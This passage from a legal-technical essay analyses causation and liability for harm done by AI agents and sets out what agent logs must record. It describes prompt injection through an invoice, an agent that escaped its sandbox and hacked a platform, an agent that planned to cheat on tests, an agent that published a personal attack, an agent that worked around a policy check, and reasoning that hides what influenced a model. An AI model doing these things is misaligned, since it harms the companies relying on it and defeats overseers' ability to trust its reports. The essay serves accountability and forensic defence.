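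The disagreement matters in the case of Alice's personal assistant, which broke into a cloud provider's servers. The group doubted that knowing "the unforeseen would happen" was enough to satisfy the remoteness test without a defined type of harm. This seems the better reading of the English cases. If a general expectation of surprises were enough, remoteness would not limit claims about AI agents.

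However, what people can foresee changes over time, and courts assess foreseeability as of the date the defendant breached its duty, not the date of the trial. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes OpenAI's reported disclosure in July 2026 that an agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. A supplier that released a similar agent the following month would find it much harder to argue that hacking was unforeseeable than one that had released it a year earlier.

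California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, rules out the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence.

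A supplier in California therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its agent decided to break into the server. It can still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. Judges may find the two arguments hard to distinguish, because the same testimony about surprising behaviour could support either. In a multi-agent deployment, a supplier may also want to blame another firm's agent. An AI agent is not legally a person or an entity, so the supplier would need evidence that the other firm was at fault.

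The four chains below assume that the claimant has already proved a breach and factual causation. Only the reach of liability is in dispute.

### A false report from another agent

In the invented extension of the PocketOS case, a repair agent describes a live storage volume as test data, and another supplier's infrastructure agent deletes the volume. Suppose the repair agent's supplier was careless because it released the agent even though its own tests had shown the agent presenting guesses as facts.

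PocketOS would argue that the infrastructure agent's response was part of the risk of a false description, because agents send reports so that other agents can act on them, and deleting the wrong data is one of the main dangers when a description is false. The supplier would answer that an infrastructure agent should check a volume before deleting it, and that nobody would expect a competent one to rely on a description from an agent it doesn't know.

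PocketOS has the better argument in most versions of these facts, because one firm's failure to catch a mistake does not usually excuse the firm that made it, and both can be liable. The supplier has a better defense if its agent marked the description as unverified, or if the contract made the other supplier responsible for checking. Its defense is stronger still if the infrastructure agent saw a label marking the volume as live and deleted it anyway. In that case, the investigator should return to factual cause, since the agent might have deleted the volume even without the false report.

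### An instruction planted in a document

Suppose the fraudster hides an instruction in the $40,000 invoice that tells any AI system reading it to report the bank details as verified. The checking agent obeys. The company sues the agent's supplier for failing to stop the agent from following instructions found in documents.

The supplier can argue that a stranger deliberately committed the crime, and compare itself to a manufacturer whose knife is misused. The company can reply that this crime was exactly what the supplier had to guard against. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. The Taskforce's exceptions also help the company, since they include a party that could and should have prevented the misuse but didn't.

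The developer of the underlying model is in a stronger position. The Taskforce thinks that the more general-purpose an AI system is, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its developer is liable for misuse. A&O Shearman doubts that knives are a good comparison for models that could do far more damage, but it expects such liability to be very rare. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap knowing that workers in Bangladesh would probably dismantle it in dangerous conditions. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the broker had created a source of danger and owed a duty of care.

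The deciding facts are what the supplier knew about planted instructions when it deployed the agent, what defences were available, and whether it knew the agent would read documents from outsiders. The type of harm also matters. If the hidden text had made the agent email the company's payroll file to the fraudster, the supplier could argue that its task was to prevent bad payments and that a leak of staff data was a different type of harm. That argument would be weaker if the supplier had given an invoice checker both an email tool and access to the payroll file.

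### An approval without a check

Suppose the agent only recommends the payment, and an employee approves it after two seconds without opening the invoice. The supplier would argue that a person with authority made the final decision, and that the approval step existed to catch this kind of mistake.

The company would argue that any supplier should expect hurried approval. An employee who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks and no other work. If the approval did not break the chain of causation, the company's own carelessness might still reduce its damages, but Pinsent Masons notes that contributory negligence never extinguishes liability. If a court put the company's share of responsibility at 25%, the supplier would owe $30,000.

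What the employee saw is probably the most important fact. An approval screen that showed only the payee's name and an amount gave the employee little chance of noticing a changed bank account. If the screen displayed a clear warning about the account and the employee dismissed it, the supplier has a much better case that this decision broke the chain of causation. That case would be stronger still if the employee knew about the fraud and approved the payment anyway. A court would also consider who set the workload and whether the supplier had advertised human approval as a safeguard.

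Yao (2026) makes a similar distinction for professionals in *Acting with AI*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then kept defending the cases after others questioned whether they existed. Yao argues that professionals must question an AI system's advice, but that more of the responsibility moves to the developer if the interface hides the uncertainty or sources they need to do so.

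### Two agents in a loop

A restaurant group's agent orders $500 of fish and resends the order every 30 seconds until it receives a confirmation. The wholesaler's agent treats every message as a new order and waits for 60 seconds without a message before confirming, so it never confirms. After an hour the wholesaler has packed 120 orders, the group refuses 119 of them, and $59,500 of fish spoils. The wholesaler sues the supplier of the ordering agent.

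The supplier would argue that its agent had worked with every other wholesaler and that nobody could have predicted this combination. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce itself recognises that multi-agent systems can behave unpredictably. The wholesaler would rely on *Hughes*, arguing that duplicate orders are an obvious danger of sending an order repeatedly and that only the way they arose was new.

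The wholesaler's argument is strong here because the harm is easy to foresee. It would be weaker if the two agents had invented a private shorthand and misunderstood each other. Evidence of earlier duplicate orders would help the wholesaler, as would evidence that nothing capped repeated orders. The supplier would ask whether the wholesaler ignored an alert during that hour, and why its agent accepted 120 identical orders. If both suppliers designed and tested their agents with reasonable care, there is no breach and proximate cause does not arise.

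The contract between the restaurant group and the wholesaler may matter more than negligence. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which the Singapore paper discusses, a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials and lost its market data. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court held the trades binding because the programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the mistake. Under the majority's approach, the group might have to pay for all 120 orders, but it is unsettled whether that approach applies to agents whose choices involve chance.

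### Proposals for new rules

Yao thinks foreseeability is a poor guide when neither the user nor the developer could have predicted the particular steps an agent took. Accepting that failures in general are foreseeable may help establish a duty, but it does not divide fault among several parties. Yao would instead look for the point where the agent departed from its assigned task.

One of Yao's examples is an agent whose user asked it to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A court would ask four questions:

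- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the agent's recorded subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor because the sponsorship was a means to the user's goal. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would then tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments. Yao compares an agent that adopts a new goal of its own to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

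Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer would have to provide confirmation before high-risk actions, information about uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goals, and reliable records. A court could check for these features more easily than it could decide whether somebody should have foreseen one strange act. But the comparisons with contractors and employees are imperfect. An AI agent cannot be sued as an independent contractor can. An employee's private errand ends the employer's vicarious liability, but English law imposes no such liability for an AI agent. Yao also calls the design choice the proximate cause of the agent's departure from its task, which assumes the answer to the disputed question. The paper's four examples each centre on one AI system, so they offer little help with the fish orders.

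The American Law Institute is preparing principles that may carry more weight with courts. Its Council approved the project in October 2024, according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and only members and participants can read the drafts. Mark Geistfeld, the law professor leading the work, said in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* that courts have decided too few AI cases to restate. The project therefore applies existing tort law to AI, and will include rules on causation. The Council and then the membership must approve each part. Geistfeld expects the project to take at least a decade, but thinks courts will cite preliminary drafts before then.

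## What the logs must record

Before anyone knows there will be a dispute, somebody has to record whether an agent stayed within its permissions, which of two messages reached it first, and what an employee saw before approving a payment. The table lists the records each test needs. The later tests also need the records listed for the earlier ones.

| Record | Test that needs it | What nobody can decide without it |
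|---|---|---|
| Which agent instance acted, and who ran it | But-for | Whose act to change |
| Model version and prompt version | But-for | Whether a certified or corrected version would have acted differently |
| Exact context the model received | But-for | Whether the agent had the bank details, the warning or the planted instruction in front of it |
| Action, with all its details | But-for | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
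| Tool's response | But-for | Whether the tool refused, failed or returned false information |
| Effect in the world | But-for | Whether this action led to the harm |
| Messages that the network dropped or delayed | But-for, actual cause | Whether an agent ignored a message or never received it |
| Rule that combined the agents' outputs | Actual cause | Whether the harm needed every output, any one of them or only the first |
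| Message that triggered each action | Actual cause | Which of two sufficient events pre-empted the other |
| Order of events at each agent | Actual cause | Which message arrived first, and whether one agent could have copied another |
| Actions in a queue, blocked or overtaken by others | Actual cause | Whether something else would have caused the harm anyway |
| Authority granted to the agent | Proximate cause | Whether the act was part of the assigned task |
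| Warnings, and who saw them | Proximate cause | What each party could foresee |
| Who approved what, on what information | Proximate cause | Whether a later human decision broke the chain of causation |
| Snapshots of files, databases and messages in transit | Re-running | Whether the re-run starts where the real run was |
| Sampling settings | Re-running | Whether the re-run agent makes each choice with the original probabilities |
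| Position of each random stream | Exact re-running | What would have happened under the same luck |

Recording more of everything else doesn't make up for a missing field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a tool needs a user's prior approval. If no entry contains a field that the rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. The same is true of causation. Even with a thousand entries about the $40,000 payment, nobody can tell rule (b), under which either approval was enough, from rule (c), under which only the first counted, unless some entry shows which approval the payment agent acted on.

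### What the agent saw and what it changed

The log should record the exact text sent to the model, which Shah lists as the system prompt, tool descriptions and full message history. Agent software assembles this text for each call from templates, memory and search results, so an investigator who has only the template and today's database can't reconstruct what the model received last month.

Even a log of the exact text may not show which source an agent relied on. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examines what an investigator can establish after an automated transfer. To trace where the destination account appeared beforehand, its method checks whether the account number was in the user's request and which earlier outside records contained it. In the payment example, the fraudster's number might be in both the invoice and the altered vendor record. The log would then prove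 that agent A received both, but not which one it relied on. Someone may guess correctly, and several readers may agree, but the log still doesn't establish the answer.

The logs must record actions in the same detail. If an entry records that A queried a database but omits the query and the returned data, no one can check whether A compared the invoice with the vendor's bank details.

The tool's response is weaker evidence than the effect itself. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, simulated robot accidents in which two commands had identical entries in the transcript. In one version, both commands took effect, and either alone was enough to cause the accident. In the other, a lockout stopped the second command from taking effect. Methods that read only the transcript gave the same answer for both versions, so they were always wrong about one. Du and Chen's own method distinguished the versions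 every time because it also had evidence of the physical effect, so the result supports recording effects more than it supports their method of analysis. For a payment, the equivalent evidence is the bank statement.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. The state beforehand matters because an agent can fail because of something another agent left behind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment, ChainSWE, in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the software, but only 36.5% when they had to build on the results of earlier repairs.

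### Messages that never arrived and actions that never happened

In Sharma's simulation, an agent mishandled a paid order because the message reporting the payment never reached the system it was checking. Investigators can detect such a loss only if the sender logs each message it sends and the recipient logs each message it receives. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed logging design, also numbers the messages in each channel. If the payment agent has messages 1, 2 and 4 from agent B, message 3 is missing. Losing the last message in a channel leaves no gap in the numbering, so the sender should regularly report how many messages it has sent.

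Many logs also omit failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log records only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it. For causation, the important failures are those that would have caused the harm if something else had not happened first. One example is the noon batch program that would have paid the fraudulent invoice anyway, and its queue is the evidence for this.

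The log needs an entry for every payment the monitoring agent examines, whether or not it raises an alert. Otherwise, a missing alert could mean either that the agent examined the payment and saw nothing wrong or that it wasn't running. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each stage of a run for the same reason, but they regard the general problem of distinguishing events that didn't happen from events that nobody recorded as unsolved.

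### Authority, warnings and approvals

Yao treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its authorised task. In one of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its proposed code was rejected. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, reply to people and write a blog, and had not read the post. A court would need the operator's instructions and the agent's permissions from the day of the post to decide whether the agent had authority to publish it, since both may have changed later.

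An approval entry needs to include a copy of the screen the employee saw and the length of time it was open. The entry "Approved by J. Smith" would be the same whether the screen displayed a warning about a changed bank account or only a name and an amount.

Some of the evidence on foreseeability is outside the log of the run. A supplier's test results, earlier incident reports and warnings to customers show what it knew when it released an agent, so these need dates too.

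### Why timestamps do not prove order

Suppose the logs record agent A's approval at 10:00:00.120 and agent B's at 10:00:00.480, but the agents run on different machines and B's clock is half a second fast. B actually approved at 09:59:59.980, before A.

Packt's *clock skew adjustment*, part of a book on tracing software, reports that the clocks of synchronised servers agree to within about a millisecond at best. That would be precise enough for the 360-millisecond gap here if the company can prove that the clocks were synchronised that morning, but they may not have been. Paice (2026), in *Opentelemetry*, describes a transaction that took 56.5 milliseconds but appeared to take over 26 seconds because one machine's clock was about 26 seconds out. The viewing program, Jaeger, has a setting that shifts such times until they look sensible, so an investigator should ask for the stored times and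 not rely on a screenshot.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. A process is anything whose own events form a single sequence, such as one agent or one database. Event a happened before event b if one of these is true:

1. Both are in the same process, and a came first.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
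3. A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

One event "happened before" another if the first could have influenced the second. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, so neither could have influenced the other.

Rule (c) depends on the order in which the approvals reached the payment agent. Both arrivals are events in one process, so the sequence of the payment agent's own log entries shows their order without a clock. The order in which A and B approved may remain unknown, but that matters only if B might have copied A. To check, the investigator looks for a chain of entries from A's verdict to B's, such as an entry in which A writes its verdict to the invoice database and a later one in which B reads it. Unless such a chain exists, B did not copy A through any channel the log covers. If one does exist, the investigator can re-run B without A's verdict to test whether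 B copied it.

Lamport also described counters that track this order. Each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. The recipient then moves its own counter past that value. Suppose A sends its approval with the number 5 and B sends its approval with the number 2. If the payment agent receives A's first, it might number the two arrivals 6 and 7. An event always has a lower number than any later event it could have influenced, but a lower number doesn't show that one event could have influenced another. B's approval has the lower number here only because B had handled fewer events, so the numbers don't prove that B approved first.

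Parent identifiers record the links directly. W3C's *Trace Context* is a common format for a header that services send with requests. The header has one identifier for the whole job and another for the request that led to this one, which W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft, calls the parent-id. If each service stores both, an investigator can follow the links from the payment back to the original task. The links can also reveal a lost entry. Honeycomb's *Common questions when troubleshooting your trace data* explains that the company's viewer displays a row labelled "(missing)" when an entry's parent isn't in storage.

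The header has room for only one parent, though, and under rule (a) the payment depended on two approvals. The entry therefore needs a separate list of every message the action depended on.

Working out the links afterwards is much harder. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to reconstruct them from ordinary logs. In one failed run, an orchestrating agent noted a requirement, such as a five-minute walk, and a browsing agent then missed it. The log did not show whether the orchestrating agent had failed to pass it on or the browsing agent had failed to apply it. A stored copy of the message the browsing agent received would have settled this. The method identified the step that experts had labelled in 29% of runs by hand-built systems and 52% of runs by automatically assembled ones.

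### A sample entry for the payment

These fields would be the same under all three payment rules:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Payment agent, instance 7, program version 3.2 |
| Place in the agent's own sequence | 44 |
| Action | Pay $40,000 on invoice 5520 to the account ending 3317 |
| Credential | Key P-7, which no other agent uses |
| Authority | May pay invoices up to $50,000 without human approval |
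| Bank's response | Accepted, reference 90417 |
| Effect | $40,000 left the company's account, according to the bank's statement |

The remaining fields tell the rules apart:

| Field | Rule (a) | Rule (b) | Rule (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Pay once both agents have approved | At the scheduled check, pay if either agent has approved | Pay on the first approval and ignore later ones |
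| Payment agent's sequence | 41: A's approval arrives; 42: B's approval arrives; 43: payment joins the queue; 44: payment goes out | 41: A's approval arrives; 42: B's approval arrives; 43: check runs and payment joins the queue; 44: payment goes out | 41: A's approval arrives; 42: payment joins the queue; 43: B's approval arrives; 44: payment goes out |
| Trigger | B's approval, which completed the pair | The scheduled check | A's approval |
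| Approvals used | A's and B's | A's and B's | A's |
| Approvals not used | None | None | B's, because the payment was already in the queue |

The sequence distinguishes rule (c) from the others, because under (c) B's approval arrived after the payment had joined the queue and so can't have triggered it. Rules (a) and (b) have almost the same sequence, so the investigator needs the rule itself to tell them apart. The trigger is not always the only cause, since under rule (a) B's approval triggered the payment but A's approval was just as necessary.

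If the payment agent runs on a language model, nobody can fill in "approvals used" with the same confidence. But the software around the model can record which messages were in the context when the model generated the payment command. If B's approval was not yet there, it played no part in that decision. If both approvals were there, the investigator has to re-run the agent once without each approval.

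In Du and Chen's system, each sender signs its messages and includes in each one a list of the earlier messages it is acting on. They treat this list as an admission by the sender. That is reasonable for a conventional program, whose code determines what goes on the list. When a language model writes the list, it is only the model's account of its own reasons, which can be wrong.

### Shared credentials, summaries and company borders

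If three agents use the same API key, the bank's log shows the key but not which agent used it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents attach identifiers to their requests, which could point to a particular copy of an agent and, through it, to the user, developer and deployer. Any program could send a false identifier, so a separate key for each agent is better evidence. The log should store the key's name, not the key itself. Otherwise the log becomes another file where an agent might find a working credential, as happened at PocketOS.

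Agents that run for a long time replace their older messages with a summary to save space. The log must keep both the original messages and the summary, and mark which one the model received. A re-run from the originals alone would give the agent information it no longer had, and the summary alone doesn't show whether a warning was missing from the start or got lost in the summarising. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Min and colleagues that needed both versions. At 590 points where an agent had summarised its history, the researchers continued the run three to five times with the new summary and three to five times with a fuller history. An investigator can make the same comparison if the log has both.

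When a job crosses from one company to another, each may keep a good log and still be unable to match its entries with the other's. Sardianos and colleagues note that the evidence can be divided among a model provider, the makers of the orchestration software, a tool provider and the deployer. They propose that each company continuously publish hashes of its log and disclose the contents only under legal process. If a company later changed an entry, its log would no longer match the published hash. In the invented extension of the PocketOS case, a repair agent tells another supplier's infrastructure agent that a live volume is test data. If both suppliers had logged that message under the same number and published hashes that day, neither could later change its copy without the other noticing.

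### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. But the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, or give a different reason.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time in experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a range of 1% to 20% for the same experiments. It also cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose reasoning was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.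 Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

A model's reasoning can also leave out a cause of its choice when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) lists one such case, in which a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and explained in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit.

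Silence in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a planted instruction did or did not influence the checking agent. Suppose also that an agent under its influence would mention the instruction 20% of the time, and that an agent it had not influenced would never mention it. If the reasoning does not mention it, the probability of influence falls only from 50% to

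(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

Sardianos and colleagues keep an agent's account of its own reasoning in the record but don't count it as a causal link. This is right for the question of why the model acted, but it goes too far if the model rereads that reasoning before its next step, because the text is then an input that can affect what happens next. An investigator can test for this effect by changing a sentence in the reasoning and letting the agent continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a similar method, inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether the model's continuation follows them.

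### Who wrote the log

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software.

The usual protection is to make later changes detectable. Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
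- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a chain of hashes links the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries.

None of these levels prevents the software from writing a false entry. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool. They then made the tool leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

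Logs can also be incomplete unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the framework rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. Across all the frameworks tested, the researchers found misleading gaps or errors in 33 of 365 unaltered logs, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

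Even careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger at the points where the agent software calls the model and where it acts on its surroundings. The comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms among 84 unaltered logs, and 109 of 115 alterations in another set that covered five formats. These were coding tasks in a controlled environment, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but the approach suits real disputes because other companies often already have a second record.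 In the experiment, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the ledger exactly. For a payment, the investigator can compare the agent's log with the bank's.

Sardianos and colleagues would place independent recorders at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations of a task. A recorder misses anything that bypasses it, such as a note in a shared folder that nobody monitors. Its records are also less convincing if the company under investigation controls it. The paper describes a design, not a working system, and leaves open how much overhead the recorders would add. In a related measurement, Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond.

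### How much there is to store

Suppose a run makes 50 model calls, each with 30,000 tokens of context. At about four bytes per token, the context for the run takes up 50 × 30,000 × 4 = 6,000,000 bytes, or 6 MB. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would collect about 6 GB of text a day, or 2.2 TB a year.

Most of this text is repeated, because each call usually includes everything from the previous one. If the context grows by 1,200 tokens a call, it averages about 30,000 tokens over 50 calls and ends at 60,000. The company could store each piece of text once, which takes 240,000 bytes at 4 bytes a token, and keep a list of the pieces that went into each call.

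Snapshots take up the most storage. Copying a 2 GB database before each of the 50 calls would take 100 GB for a single run, more than 16,000 times as much as the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that taking snapshots now requires few resources, but the company still has to store them. Copying the database once a day and logging every change would take less storage and still let an investigator rebuild its state at any point. The company should test some rebuilt states before an incident, because a matching hash does not show that a snapshot is complete.

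Sardianos and colleagues propose storing the seed, sampling settings, model version and all tool responses for each run. Their list omits the position in each random stream, which often takes up only a few bytes. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, restoration failed without this position and was exact with it.

### Access, privacy and retention

A complete log of the payment agents would contain customers' invoices, bank details and employees' messages. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that as agents do more for people, records about the agents also become records about those people. They proposed limiting both the detail in the records and how readers can access them. Readers could get only totals, records without names, or identifiable records. They could see everything at that level of detail, run approved searches, or request particular entries for a stated reason. Someone investigating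 the $40,000 payment needs identifiable records, but only those connected with invoice 5520 and the agents that handled it.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should include the exact model and system version, the tools and a redacted log. The company should keep the full inputs and outputs of every component and provide them to investigators on request. Careless redaction can destroy causal evidence. If someone blacks out every account number, nobody can see that the invoice and the vendor record had the same one. Replacing each number with its own code everywhere it appears keeps the match visible.

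Hashing an eight-digit account number doesn't hide it, because there are only 100 million possible values and anyone with the hash can hash them all to find the match. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps the random number secret. The company also needs to store that number so it can check the data against the hash later.

How long a record is kept often depends on the provider. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the provider kept nothing by default. These customers must store their own copies and have no second record from the provider. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that a company extends when an investigation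 begins, with longer periods from the start for riskier work such as financial decisions.

Sardianos and colleagues consider even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs short compared with how long lawsuits take. They propose deleting the logs' content on schedule but keeping the hashes for years, since hashes are small. This helps only if someone else has kept a copy of the content, because a hash can authenticate a copy but can't recreate it.

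### Proposals for incident records

Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper, published before most companies used agents regularly, proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It suggested that both the deployer and the tool provider keep logs, because each sees a different part of what happens. It left the level of detail to be set according to the risk.

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues turned this into a list of information for incident investigators. They group the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training and instructions), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (visible faults in how an agent handled its task). They apply this framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public reports explained what could happen but not why the agent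 complied. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences to find out why. Their table of information needs includes timestamps, seeds and logs from every component. It omits the rule that combined several agents' outputs and the order in which their messages arrived, both of which are needed to resolve the payment example.

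The 2026 proposals pay more attention to several agents and to logs that may be false. Sardianos and colleagues would have each deployer publish, before it starts, a signed statement of what its logs will be able to prove. They also limit what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A reading of the log | Hypotheses only |
| A sealed log with no gaps | A description of what the log recorded, and advice on repairs |
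| The same, plus re-runs with the act removed | A finding of causation |
| The same, plus independent records from other organisations | A finding that names a responsible person or firm |

These limits can help a company decide what to log, but civil courts don't follow them. A court decides which account is more likely based on whatever evidence the parties have, and it can hold a firm liable without a re-run.

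## What standards and laws already require to be logged

Most companies will log whatever their agent software records by default, plus anything the law requires. Those logs are unlikely to include the records needed to settle the payment example, which are the rule for combining the approvals and the approval that the payment agent acted on.

### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how software reports its own activity. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model, with its start and end times and usually a link to the operation that led to it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the fields for operations by AI agents. In the version of April 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", so they could change. These are the levels for a span that records an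 agent's run:

| Field | Level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation; model provider | Required |
| Agent's name and version | Required when available |
| Agent's identifier | Required if applicable |
| Random seed | Required if the request includes one |
| Temperature; model that actually responded | Recommended |
| Messages to and from the model; its standing instructions | Only if somebody switches them on |
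| Definitions of the tools | Only if somebody switches them on, and not recommended as a default because of their size |

A company can therefore follow the conventions and still be unable to tell its two checking agents apart. If the developer never gave the agents names or identifiers, the log might show only that two agents ran on models from the same provider. Each span has its own identifier, which separates the two runs but doesn't show which agent performed each one.

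Message logging is off by default for a good reason: the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. But investigators badly need the messages, since Chen and colleagues found that the decisive step is much harder to find without the agents' inputs. The conventions also let software shorten the messages it stores. Unless the software marks the cut, an investigator could wrongly conclude that a warning near the end of a message never reached the agent.

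OpenTelemetry's general format lets one span link to several earlier ones, so the span for the $40,000 payment could list both approvals. The agent conventions do not require these links, and they have no field for the payment rule, the agent's authority or its position in a sequence of random numbers. OpenTelemetry has moved these conventions to a separate repository, and *Generative AI semantic conventions* is now only a notice of the move. A company should record which version its software followed, because a missing field may mean only that that version did not define it.

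### PROV and PROV-AGENT

Unlike OpenTelemetry's spans, which describe operations, a provenance format describes where data came from. The most widely used is PROV, a W3C standard. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains that PROV has three core classes: entities, which are data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software responsible for activities. An employee who approves a payment is therefore an "agent" in PROV. Standard links between the classes record, for example, that an activity used one entity and generated another.

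PROV-AGENT extends this to AI agents. It records each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with settings such as temperature, and generates a response. It also links the call to the tool the agent ran and to the ordinary tasks before and after it. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent reviews simulation results for each printed layer and each decision informs the next. Someone who finds a bad layer can follow the links back through earlier decisions to the sensor data. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still being developed, and the demonstration did not measure how often people found the right cause.

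In the payment example, such a graph is the same under rule (a), which requires both approvals, and rule (b), where either is enough, because the payment used A's approval and B's in both cases. Rule (c) gives a different graph if the software links the payment only to the approval that triggered it. PROV lets a recorder attach a plan to an activity, and the plan could contain the payment rule, but PROV doesn't require one. Without the rule, an investigator can use the graph to choose the variables for a structural causal model but has to get the equations from somewhere else.

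The first implementation of PROV-AGENT recorded only each agent's identifier and name, although the format can hold more, including model and tool versions. If the company alleged that B's supplier had deployed an uncertified version, that record would not show which version ran.

### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which is only a proposal. At least four drafts from 2026 deal with records of AI agents' actions, and each addresses a different gap.

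Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events. They want records that link what the user intended, who delegated the task, what authority each agent had and what it finally did. In the invented extension of the PocketOS case, such records would connect the infrastructure agent's deletion of the live volume to the repair agent's request and, through that request, to the orchestrating agent's instructions. These links are useful evidence for both proximate cause and the but-for test.

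*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording the messages an agent exchanges, which comes closer to showing an investigator what information the agent had. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a level of trust. A chain of hashes links the entries, and signatures are optional. An entry with only the required fields could show that agent A approved an invoice, but not whether A had seen the vendor's bank details.

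Operators can alter the logs they control, so *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party keep the evidence after each action. Independent custody protects a record only from the moment the custodian receives it, as Dai and colleagues showed in experiments with false entries.

None of these drafts is binding. Drafts lapse after about six months unless their authors renew them, and by December 2026 every version described here except the August version of Sharif's had passed its expiry date.

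### The EU AI Act

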